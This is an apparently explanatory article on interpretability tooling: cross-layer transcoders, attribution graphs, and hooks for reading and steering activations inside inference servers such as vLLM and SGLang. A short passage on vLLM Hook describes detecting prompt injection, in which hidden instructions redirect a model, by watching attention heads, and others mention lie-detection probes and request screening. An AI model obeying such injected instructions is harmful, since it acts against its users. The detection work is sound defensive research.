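MLPs are hard to trace through because their neurons are nonlinear, so an earlier latent's effect on a neuron's output depends on the neuron's other inputs. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP. It takes the MLP's input, activates a few latents and predicts the MLP's output from them.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its latents read the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the latents $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

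$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A model that uses these predictions instead of its MLPs still works, but it doesn't match the original very closely. For an 18-layer research model at Anthropic, the best version chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded the easy cases.

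To study one prompt, the researchers therefore run the real model first and use its values to correct the replacement. They add the transcoder's error at each layer back in as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and layer normalization denominators at their values from the real run. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt.

Between any two latents, there are now only additions and multiplications by constants, so the effects are linear. Suppose a Texas latent has the value 4, an attention head passes its direction on with a weight of 0.5, and the result has a dot product of 0.3 with the direction that a "say Austin" latent reads. The Texas latent then contributes 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the other latent's score. In general, the effect of a source latent $s$ on a later latent $t$ is

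$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_\ell \; e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's value, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the direction the target reads, and $J_\ell$ represents the frozen network between them. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the effects of all sources on one target.

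The full graph is too large to read. About a hundred latents are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the answer, then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. That can still be hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar latents by hand into supernodes.

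Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that token. When Anthropic's 18-layer model completed the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mattered mainly by directing attention. Neuronpedia hosts a 2026 release from the research group OpenMOSS that adds attention to the graphs.

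### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a CLT of 30 million latents. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

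The graph contained both a multi-step route from Dallas to Austin and a direct shortcut. In the multi-step route, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which promoted a group of latents that makes the model say "Austin". The word "capital" activated a group for saying the name of a capital, which promoted the same "Austin" group.

A graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same answer as Haiku by a different route, so the team tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened but the "say a capital" group hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The last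 test is the most convincing, because a model that relied only on the memorized link would still have answered "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues chose this example because their method worked on it. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The cost of writing to every later layer

CLTs are expensive because each latent needs a separate direction for every layer it writes to. In a model with $L$ layers, a latent in the first layer needs $L$ directions and one in the last layer needs one. With $F$ latents per layer and a residual stream of width $d$, the decoders hold

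$$\frac{L(L+1)}{2} \times F \times d$$

numbers, compared with $L \times F \times d$ for ordinary transcoders, which write only to their own layer. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and a width of 1,152. With 10,000 latents per layer, its cross-layer decoders would have 351 × 10,000 × 1,152, or about 4.0 billion parameters. Ordinary decoders would have 0.3 billion.

The table repeats the calculation for larger models, still with 10,000 latents per layer. The last column assumes 16 bytes per parameter during training, as in the earlier estimates for SAELens.

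| Model | Layers | Width | Ordinary decoders | Cross-layer decoders | Memory to train cross-layer decoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 0.3 billion | 4.0 billion | 65 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 3.3 billion | 105 billion | 1.7 TB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 6.6 billion | 265 billion | 4.2 TB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 21 billion | 1.3 trillion | 21 TB |

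These figures are probably too low for the big models, which would need many more than 10,000 latents per layer. In Llama 3.1 405B, the residual stream alone has more than 10,000 dimensions.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT takes 210 H100-hours for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 for Gemma 2 9B, or about one day and 20 days on a server with eight GPUs. In their setup, each chip does the same amount of arithmetic for either kind of transcoder, but exchanges $L$ times as much data over the network for a CLT.

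They still consider CLTs worth the extra compute. With ordinary transcoders, a concept that persists through ten layers may show up as ten latents, which clutter the graph. A CLT can represent the concept once, so it needs fewer latents in total. With equal training compute, CLTs did as well as ordinary transcoders or better. But they say that ordinary transcoders, or even plain neurons, can also produce useful graphs. Most of the open work has used one of these options, which take less compute.

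### circuit-tracer

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced the open-source library circuit-tracer. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it in the company's fellowship programme, with two authors of the Haiku research as mentors. Decode Research, the organization behind Neuronpedia, built a web version. The first supported models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

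Anthropic's dictionaries fit only its own models, so for Gemma 2 2B the library uses the ordinary transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. By default, the library runs the model through TransformerLens, and its viewer is the one Anthropic built for its papers. Running the method on an open model took a new implementation of the tracing algorithm, but much of the rest already existed.

The library added support for CLTs in August 2025. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) used a CLT with 2.5 million latents for Gemma 2 2B. By the formula above, its decoders have nearly 80 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the model. The library keeps decoders on disk and loads only the parts it needs, so its memory use stays close to that of the model alone. Gemma 2 2B fits on a free online GPU with 15 GB of memory.

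With this CLT, Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment and again found Texas latents in the middle of the graph. They multiplied these by −4 and set the California latents to 10 times their normal value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 percent, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30 percent. The interventions were large and the swap was only partial, but the result suggests that a 2-billion-parameter model also uses the state as an intermediate step.

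By November 2025, *circuit-tracer* had handled models of up to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues put the previous limit for open feature-circuit software at 2 billion. Version 0.5.0, from April 2026, lists Gemma 3 27B as the largest supported model, using ordinary transcoders from Gemma Scope 2. It also lists a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The Gemma 3 models need NNsight instead of TransformerLens, and the developers still describe NNsight support as experimental and slower.

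Some of the new transcoders have a skip connection, a linear map from the MLP's input to its output that runs alongside the latents. According to the library's release notes, circuit-tracer at first ignored this map when it calculated the transcoder's error, so the graphs overstated how much the transcoder had missed. The developers fixed this bug in January 2026.

The library, as described in the 2025 paper, required the whole model to fit on a single GPU. Gemma 3 27B fits on one with 80 GB of memory, but a 70-billion-parameter model wouldn't, even if someone had trained transcoders for all 80 layers.

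### Training cross-layer transcoders in the open

The circuit-tracer library doesn't train transcoders, and Anthropic has kept its own training software private. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) built an open replacement and trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 65,536 latents per layer for Llama 3.2 1B, which took 17 hours on eight H100s. The CLT's decoders have about 18 billion parameters, while Llama 3.2 1B itself has just over one billion.

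Draye and colleagues split the latents across GPUs, as Anthropic had, and compressed the stored activations from about 20 TB to 4 TB. They describe their library as the first open one to train a CLT at this scale. But finished CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B were already available, and Neuronpedia had listed a training library designed for people with few GPUs, from the research group EleutherAI.

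Google DeepMind had far more hardware, but full CLTs were still too expensive for most of its models. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained them only for the 270-million- and 1-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. They reduced the cost in three ways:

- Sparse kernels, based on the ones OpenAI wrote for its GPT-4 dictionary, skip the latents that are off. The arithmetic then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. Anthropic's team had suggested this for CLTs but hadn't implemented it.
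- The team split the decoders across many chips. This doesn't reduce the number of parameters, which still grows with the square of the number of layers, but no chip has to hold them all.
- Training started from finished single-layer dictionaries. Simply joining these together gave many copies of the same concept, so the team went through the layers in order and skipped latents that resembled ones they had already chosen. They then lowered the number of active latents gradually over 50,000 steps.

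They compared the resulting graphs with those from ordinary transcoders and, like Anthropic, generally found that CLTs needed fewer nodes and edges. In their published chart, which covers one acronym prompt on Gemma 3 1B, the CLT's graph accounted for more of the influence on the answer for any given number of latents. Adding skip connections improved the graphs from both kinds of transcoder.

People can still use the release's ordinary transcoders to trace circuits in the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, but the graphs will probably be larger and take longer to interpret.

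### Tracing with neurons

Researchers don't need to train anything extra if they trace the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues did this for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering those neurons.

*ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling. On the same model, switching off a group the software had labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 percent. Switching off a group for capital cities made the model answer "Texas". The team also ran the system on Qwen3 32B, which Hugging Face's loader split by layers across several GPUs, as it does for TransformerLens. To make the tracing code fast enough, they replaced NNsight with ordinary PyTorch hooks.

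### Looking for Haiku's planning in open models

The open tools also let outsiders check whether Anthropic's findings apply to other models. In one of those findings, Haiku was given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" were active before Haiku began the second line, and changing them changed the rhyme.

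In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They describe this as the largest feature-circuit study of open models so far. They counted a model as planning only if a latent for a future word both caused the model to produce that word and shaped the words leading up to it.

They began with a simpler task, completing "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" over "a" if it is going to say "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually did this correctly. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and those in between had latents for the planned word but used them less reliably. When the team multiplied these latents by five on sentences that a model had got wrong, the correct "an" became much more likely.

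On rhyming couplets, the larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time and often had latents for the sound they needed. But they seldom planned far ahead, and even the largest didn't shape the line to fit its last word. Haiku may simply be more capable. Its transcoder was also much larger, yet Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The Qwen transcoders could also have missed some planning.

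## Reading activations from models near a trillion parameters

circuit-tracer was written for models that fit on one GPU, and a trillion-parameter model needs at least eight. Hugging Face's library, on which TransformerLens and NNsight normally rely, can spread a model over several GPUs but runs it slowly. Inference servers such as vLLM and SGLang, both open source, get far more text per second out of the same hardware. Several groups have therefore put hooks inside these servers. A hook copied from a notebook usually fails there, because the techniques that make a server fast also change or remove what the hook relies on.

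### Prefill and decode

An inference server handles each request in two phases. In prefill, it runs the model on the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, running the model once per token. Attention heads need a key vector and a value vector from every earlier token, so the server keeps these in GPU memory, in a store called the KV cache, and reuses them.

A prefill run may process thousands of tokens, so the GPU spends most of its time on arithmetic. A decode run produces only one token for each request, but the GPU still has to read the weights from memory, and that takes longer than the arithmetic.

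People who collect activations to train a dictionary only need to run prefill. If they want activations from the model's own answers, they can save the answers as text and send them back as prompts. Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so prefill gives the same vectors as decode, apart from rounding. Steering has to work during decode because it changes the answer as the model writes it.

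### Why notebook hooks fail in a server

In a notebook, an activation tensor usually has three dimensions: the prompt, the token and the position in the vector. A server uses continuous batching, which assembles a new batch from the active requests before every forward pass, with some in prefill and others in decode. The server joins their tokens into one list. If one user's prompt has five tokens and another's has three, the tensor has eight rows and no dimension for the prompt.

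A notebook hook might contain the line `activation[:, -1] = 0` to set the last token's vector to zero in each prompt. On the flattened tensor, the same line sets the last number of every token's vector to zero, for both users, without raising an error. It should have changed the fifth and eighth rows instead. To find those rows, the hook has to use the server's records of where each request starts, and it must also check which user wanted the change.

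Servers also split long prompts into chunks to save memory. With chunks of 4,096 tokens, a 10,000-token document goes through the model in three runs, so a hook that saves the last token's activations saves them for three different tokens, one per chunk. The tenth token of the third chunk is token 8,202 of the document, but nobody could tell this from the tensor alone.

If a prompt begins with text that the server has recently processed, such as a standard set of instructions, the server may reuse the keys and values from the KV cache and skip those tokens, so the hook never receives their activations. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a system that screens requests by their activations. The system avoids this problem by reading only the activations of the prompt's last token, which vLLM always computes.

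Tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's computation across GPUs, adds another complication. Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, can run on eight GPUs because Moonshot released it with most of its weights at four bits each. Each GPU computes a partial result for a layer, and the GPUs then add these together so that all eight hold the same complete vector. A hook collects eight incomplete vectors if it runs before the addition and eight copies of the complete vector if it runs after.

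CUDA graphs cause the most trouble during decode. Normally, the CPU starts each GPU program, or kernel, separately. In decode, the kernels finish so quickly that starting them takes a noticeable share of the time. Servers therefore record the whole sequence once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it with the same kernels, tensor sizes and memory addresses. A replay runs no Python, so a Python hook runs only during the recording. Researchers can switch the graphs off, but decode then slows down for everyone using the server.

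Attention patterns are usually missing altogether. Most servers use a kernel called FlashAttention, which goes through the earlier tokens in blocks, uses each block's scores to update the output, and then discards the scores. This produces the same output with much less memory, but the pattern that TransformerLens offers as `hook_pattern` never reaches the GPU's main memory.

### Goodfire's pipeline for Kimi K2 Thinking

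Goodfire wanted to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking and judged that this would take activations for billions of tokens. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how the company's engineers modified SGLang to collect them. They chose SGLang over vLLM because they expected to have to change less of its code.

The engineers worked around two of the obstacles. They collected activations only during prefill, so they could leave out support for CUDA graphs, which mainly help decode. They also read the residual stream just after the MLP's output is added to it. The GPUs have already combined their partial results by then, so the engineers didn't have to write code to gather them.

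It was harder to get the activations onto disk without slowing the model down. If the GPU has to wait for every copy to reach the CPU's memory, it does nothing in the meantime. Goodfire's pipeline separates the work into four steps:

1. During the run, the server copies the activations into a staging buffer on the same GPU. This is quick because the data stays in GPU memory and the server has already reserved the space.
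2. It adds a small record to a ring buffer, a fixed-size queue whose slots it reuses. The record contains a reference to the staged activations, a note of which tokens they belong to, and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
3. A separate thread on the CPU, the "sidecar", waits for the signal and copies the activations into a part of the CPU's memory that allows fast transfers.
4. A writer thread sorts the activations, compresses them and saves them to disk.

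The writer has to reassemble documents that the server split up. It divides each batch at the boundaries between requests, then finds each token's position in its document by adding its position within the chunk to the chunk's starting position. For the tenth token of the third chunk, this is 8,192 plus 10. It then labels the pieces so that later software can join them. The engineers also had to account for a list of sequence lengths in SGLang that means different things in prefill and decode.

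One server with eight GPUs processes 14,000 tokens per second while saving activations. Ten servers therefore need about six hours for 3 billion tokens, which matches Goodfire's description of an overnight run. At 100 tokens per second, the job would take about 347 days, slightly less than the "over a year" Goodfire gives. Goodfire's estimate of close to a week for a simpler approach on the same ten servers is a more realistic comparison. It implies about 500 tokens per second for each server, so the pipeline was roughly 28 times as fast.

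The saved activations for a single layer take up about 33 TB. Uncompressed, they would take 43 TB, because Kimi K2's residual stream has 7,168 numbers per token at two bytes each. All 61 layers would take about 2.6 petabytes uncompressed, and each server would have to save 12 GB per second to keep up. The pipeline makes it practical to study one layer of a trillion-parameter model, but a full suite like Gemma Scope would still need a very large budget.

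Goodfire trained the autoencoder and used its latents to steer the model's reasoning as it was generated. The steering code builds on the same version of SGLang. Goodfire's post has much more detail on the engineering than on the autoencoder's quality. It includes a few examples but no results on how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations.

### vLLM-Lens

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released vLLM-Lens in April 2026. Its developers wanted to use probes and steering on the largest open models, partly because other researchers had found behaviours in them that they hadn't found in smaller ones. They also wanted to simplify the common practice of generating text with vLLM, then running it through the model again with Hugging Face's library to get the activations.

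Goodfire has to maintain its own version of SGLang, but vLLM-Lens (Cooney, 2026) is a plugin that people install alongside ordinary vLLM. A user adds an instruction to a normal request, for example to return the residual stream at layer 20 or to add a steering vector there. The plugin attaches PyTorch hooks to the model, then uses vLLM's records to find which rows of the batch belong to each request, and applies each instruction only to that request's rows.

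Under tensor parallelism, every GPU has to add the steering vector so that their copies of the residual stream still match. Only one GPU saves activations, since the others have the same ones. The plugin compresses the saved activations, keeps them in CPU memory and returns them with the answer.

vLLM-Lens can process requests with different instructions in the same batch. One request might run a lie-detection probe while another uses an activation oracle, a model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation that a researcher inserts into it. Activation oracles are close to the patchscope in NDIF's nnterp. vLLM-Lens also connects to Inspect, the institute's software for testing models, so researchers can include a probe in an ordinary safety test.

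vLLM-Lens's developers compared its speed with that of other tools on Meta's OPT-30B. They generated answers to 1,000 prompts on one GPU and saved the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was about 20 percent slower than vLLM running without saving activations. It was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's library, 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens.

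The figure for NNsight is odd because NNsight also ran on vLLM, yet took about 30 percent longer than Hugging Face's library. The developers think problems in version 0.6.3 caused most of the slowdown and that a planned update would fix them. When they tried the update, NNsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU, but took 1.9 times as long on four. Most of the factor of 10.6 therefore probably came from temporary problems rather than NNsight's design.

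The other two ratios are more likely to last, because they mainly reflect the difference between an inference server and Hugging Face's library. But the developers were testing their own tool, on a cluster where they had also tuned it for speed. For the libraries without automatic batching, they tried to be fair by starting at 512 prompts per batch and halving this until the job fitted in memory.

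A second test used larger models on servers with four H100s each. The developers ran three lie-detection probes on a dataset of 371 role-playing examples:

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 |

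Kimi K2.5 took little more than twice as long as Gemma 3 27B but used eight times as many GPUs, so the total GPU time was about 18 times as high for a model with 37 times as many parameters. The developers couldn't produce matching figures for NNsight because it ran out of memory when they spread a model over several servers.

vLLM-Lens was, as far as its developers knew, the only interpretability tool that supported tensor, pipeline, expert and data parallelism together. Its main limitation is that it covers only the residual stream, so a researcher who wants to read MLP neurons or the output of one attention head has to edit the plugin's source code.

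### Hooks that work with CUDA graphs

IBM's vLLM Hook, another plugin, shows how much a badly placed hook can slow down a server. Yu, Xiong and colleagues tested an early version in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026), saving the residual stream at every layer of models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. At only one request per second, the typical wait for the first token rose from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds, and later tokens took five to eight times as long as usual. The model had to wait while each hook copied data to the CPU, and the hooks prevented vLLM from replaying its CUDA graphs.

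IBM has since rewritten the plugin. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), released in November, puts the saving and steering operations inside the CUDA graph by default and reports only a small slowdown in decode, without giving a figure. The method replaces Python code with a GPU kernel that copies the activation to a fixed address. The server records this kernel along with the model's own kernels, so every replay repeats the copy, and the CPU can collect the data afterwards.

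If a replay fails to save an activation to its fixed address, the address still contains the previous one, which looks new. The system in *Language Model Security Modules* therefore saves the current step number next to the activation and refuses the request if the number is wrong. Researchers would benefit from a similar check, since a stale activation in a dataset is hard to spot later.

vLLM Hook can be used to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model reads. The detector measures how strongly certain attention heads attend to the original instructions and reports a possible attack if the level is unusually low. The example configuration lists 41 heads in an 8-billion-parameter IBM model. FlashAttention discards the attention scores, so the plugin saves the queries and keys and recomputes the scores for only those heads. According to IBM's *vLLM.hook*,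 saving data for only the last token also keeps the delay low regardless of prompt length.

Users have to find the 41 heads before they install the plugin. Ko and colleagues expect developers to do that research with other tools, then write the results in a configuration file. vLLM Hook mainly moves a finished method onto a server. They recall that the project began when a colleague asked, "Do your techniques work on vLLM?"

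### Saving more than the residual stream

Yu and colleagues built their own library, DMI-Lib, which can save most of the values inside a model. Like Goodfire's pipeline, it copies activations to a buffer on the GPU and uses a separate thread to empty the buffer, but it also works with CUDA graphs. With seven hooks in every layer, it added at most 6.8 percent to the time needed to generate a batch of answers. NNsight added between 54 and 71 percent in the same test.

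Prefill produces activations much faster than decode, so the overhead is higher during prefill. In a prefill-only test, which was also Goodfire's situation, even a small set of hooks added 13 to 32 percent overhead. With enough hooks, activations arrive faster than the GPU-CPU connection can carry them. DMI-Lib lets users choose whether to slow the model down when this happens or stop saving activations for some requests.

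Saving a value can also change the model's output slightly. Servers often merge neighbouring operations and keep the value between them at 32-bit precision. A hook on that value forces the GPU to store it in 16 bits, which rounds it. In a small Qwen model, most of DMI-Lib's hook points left the output identical to the last bit, but those on queries and keys didn't. The differences are probably too small to affect most experiments, though they could matter to someone who checks a replication by comparing exact outputs.

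In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) went further and put whole interpretability methods inside the CUDA graph. They examined 20 published methods and found they could describe each one by the part of the model it used, the layers it applied to, whether it read or changed the activation, and any condition that had to be met first. A researcher specifies these in a few lines of Python, and OrigaMI turns them into GPU kernels.

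One method makes a model refuse harmful requests. It compares the activation at layer 12 with a stored vector and, if the two are similar enough, adds a refusal direction at layers 15 to 23. In a notebook, this condition is an ordinary Python "if", which a CUDA graph can't run. OrigaMI's kernel at layer 12 instead writes a yes or no for each token to GPU memory, where the kernels at the later layers read it. A table in GPU memory also records which methods apply to each user's request.

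When Blum and colleagues steered one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OrigaMI raised the average time between tokens by 1.2 percent compared with plain vLLM, while NNsight raised it by 154 percent and TransformerLens by 443 percent. In 2024, NDIF had found no real difference in speed between NNsight and TransformerLens, but its benchmark timed activation patching on single batches and didn't compare either library with an inference server.

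OrigaMI can also save attention scores, using a modified FlashAttention kernel that keeps only scores above a chosen threshold. Each token's scores add up to 1, so a threshold of 0.1 means at most ten are saved per token. Saving only these scores takes far less memory than saving the full pattern, and it slowed decode by 4.9 percent on long prompts, compared with 22.7 percent for recomputing the scores.

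Sparse autoencoders slow a server down even with OrigaMI. One autoencoder raised the time between tokens by 2.6 to 9.1 percent, depending on the model, and five raised it by 13.5 to 42.8 percent. The server has to multiply each activation by a very large matrix, and the autoencoders take up memory that it would otherwise use for the KV cache. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, five autoencoders used 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs and reduced the number of requests the server could handle at once from about 50 to 35. A better hook wouldn't remove the extra computation or memory use, so researchers would probably monitor a busy service with autoencoders only part of the time. OrigaMI can switch the autoencoders off and give their memory back to the KV cache.

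### Hidden states in vLLM itself

vLLM's own developers added a way to save activations in version 0.18.0, but not for interpretability. They wanted it for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The guesses are better if the draft model can read the large model's residual stream, so developers need a lot of saved activations to train it.

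Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* explains that the new extraction feature uses a dummy draft model. vLLM already passes activations to draft models, each of which has its own KV cache. The dummy doesn't predict any tokens; it only stores the activations in its cache, and existing code for exporting the cache writes them to disk. Because vLLM treats the activations like any other part of the KV cache, it needs no special code to handle chunks, batches and memory.

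Activations from just four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model take up 268 MB for a text of about 8,000 tokens, too much to return in a normal response. At release, vLLM's feature saved activations only for prompt tokens and worked on a single server but not across several. *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by ProjectDMX, the team behind DMI-Lib, counted 37 saved tensors per request for vLLM's feature on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 438 for DMI-Lib.

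vLLM's feature may be enough for dictionaries of the residual stream. A group repeating Goodfire's work on a model that fits on one server could use it instead of modifying SGLang, although the first version paused the server while it wrote each file. Its developers were working on faster transfers and support for several servers. They also have a commercial reason to keep it working, unlike the developers of most interpretability software.

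### The logit lens on Llama 3.1 70B

vLLM and SGLang aren't the only way to split a model across GPUs. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, used Microsoft's DeepSpeed software to run the logit lens and steering under tensor parallelism on models of up to 70 billion parameters. Their machine had four GPUs with 48 GB each, much less than the servers in the other projects.

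The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to every layer, which would produce 128,256 scores per token at each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B. Desai and colleagues instead save the residual stream, which has 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, and apply the final matrix after the model has finished writing. For 1,500 tokens, these activations take about 2 GB, or 6 GB with the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks as well. Saving the scores for the residual stream alone would take about 31 GB.

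The system is reportedly 41 times as fast as an earlier logit lens tool on Llama 3.1 8B. The earlier tool ran the model again for each of its 32 layers, so most of the gain probably came from running the model only once. The new system's speed barely changes with model size, from 23 tokens per second on the 8-billion-parameter model to 21 on the 70-billion one. If computation were the bottleneck, the larger model would be much slower, so most of the time must be going into overhead.

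The paper also contains several errors. The caption of the table with those speeds still has a note to replace "dummy values" with measured results. The steering results list two layers, 35 and 62, that don't exist in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper also gives two different times for a run of 1,500 tokens, 61 seconds and 75 seconds. The memory calculation is sound and other groups could use the design, but they should measure the speed themselves.

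This system runs at about 20 tokens per second, which is fast enough to examine individual answers, but collecting Goodfire's 3 billion tokens with it would take nearly five years.

### Flexibility and speed

Most of the tools that run on very large models give access to fewer parts of the model. The table shows the largest model on which each group reported a test.

| Tool | Largest model tested | Values it can read | Can it change them? |
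|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's SGLang | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | Residual stream | Yes |
| vLLM-Lens | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | Residual stream | Yes |
| OrigaMI | Mistral Large, 123 billion | Eight kinds of location, including attention scores | Yes |
| Desai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Outputs of attention, MLP and whole layer | Yes |
| DMI-Lib | Qwen3-14B | Most values except attention scores | No |

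The residual stream is the easiest part to read because every GPU has a complete copy of it after each layer. It is enough for many purposes, including most probes, steering and dictionaries of the kind Goodfire trained. The head-by-head and neuron-by-neuron experiments that people learned to run on GPT-2 need values that tensor parallelism splits across GPUs or that the server never stores.

Inference servers also run only the forward pass and don't keep the intermediate values needed to compute gradients, so researchers can't use these servers for attribution patching or to build an attribution graph like the one for Dallas and Austin. Circuit tracing on a trillion-parameter model would need different software, perhaps adapted from the systems that laboratories use to train such models.

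For many experiments, the extra speed doesn't justify the restrictions. The patching sweep with John and Mary took 204 runs of a short prompt, and a researcher still working out what to patch gains more from being able to change any value than from faster runs. Speed matters when an experiment covers a billion tokens of training data or a safety test with thousands of long conversations, or when the model is so large that cluster time is expensive. Cooney suggests NNsight or TransformerLens for more flexibility, and adds that AI coding agents can easily extend vLLM-Lens with new hooks. If so, its small set of hooks may be less limiting than it looks.

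NNsight attempts to offer both. The current version, 0.8.4, includes a wrapper for vLLM, and NDIF gives each prompt in a batch its own block of code, which can access only that prompt's rows, so a researcher can write an intervention without handling the server's flattened batches. NNsight's release notes from January 2026 already list work on vLLM compatibility, and the library has had many releases since 0.6.3, the version in the vLLM-Lens benchmark. The ratio of 10.6 is therefore not a good basis for choosing between the two today. A new comparison on several servers would be more useful, because NNsight failed in that setting.

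### What the new tools took from the old ones

The fast parts of these tools come from vLLM, SGLang and DeepSpeed, and the developers wrote most of the other code specifically for this task. vLLM-Lens and the slower mode of vLLM Hook still use PyTorch's hooks, the main older code that does the same job as before.

The interfaces resemble that of TransformerLens. In DMI-Lib, as in TransformerLens, a researcher inserts an object called a `HookPoint` wherever they want to read a value, and names such as `resid_pre` are nearly the same in both. At that point, TransformerLens calls a Python function, while DMI-Lib starts a GPU kernel. Neuronpedia's interp-engine, which is built on vLLM, also uses TransformerLens-style names. In one comparison on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it gave the same outputs as Hugging Face's library about seven times as fast.

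The vLLM-Lens team credits the NNsight team with inspiring its work. Both tools let several experiments share one loaded model, as NDIF does with Llama 3.1 405B. The vLLM-Lens team is also working on an interface like Anthropic's Garçon, which would let users send their own functions to the server instead of choosing from a fixed list.

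## Do methods and findings from small models hold on larger ones?

vLLM-Lens and similar tools can now read activations from trillion-parameter models, but researchers made most of the field's discoveries on much smaller ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured the gap in their paper on NNsight by surveying 184 papers about the internals of open-weight transformers.

Researchers started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability research and removed surveys, library reports, anything from before 2019, and papers that experimented only on closed, custom or non-transformer models. For each remaining paper, they recorded the largest model it studied. In 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

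Of the surveyed papers published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied only models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25 percent. Much better open models were available by then.

The survey describes the field in 2024 using the bibliography of one review, which probably favours well-known papers over recent ones. It counted only the largest model in each paper, so many of the experiments used even smaller ones. The MMLU figure would also be hard to compare with a newer count, because the share of papers on weak models could fall sharply even if nobody moved to larger ones. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scores well above 60 percent and fits on one GPU.

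The value of research on small models for understanding larger systems depends on whether its methods still work and its findings still hold there. This varies a lot between methods.

### Probes and steering on production models

A linear probe needs one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant. A probe on the residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,193 parameters, and a model twice as wide needs a probe about twice as big. Steering adds a single vector. Compute is therefore no obstacle to using either method on a production model, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both done so.

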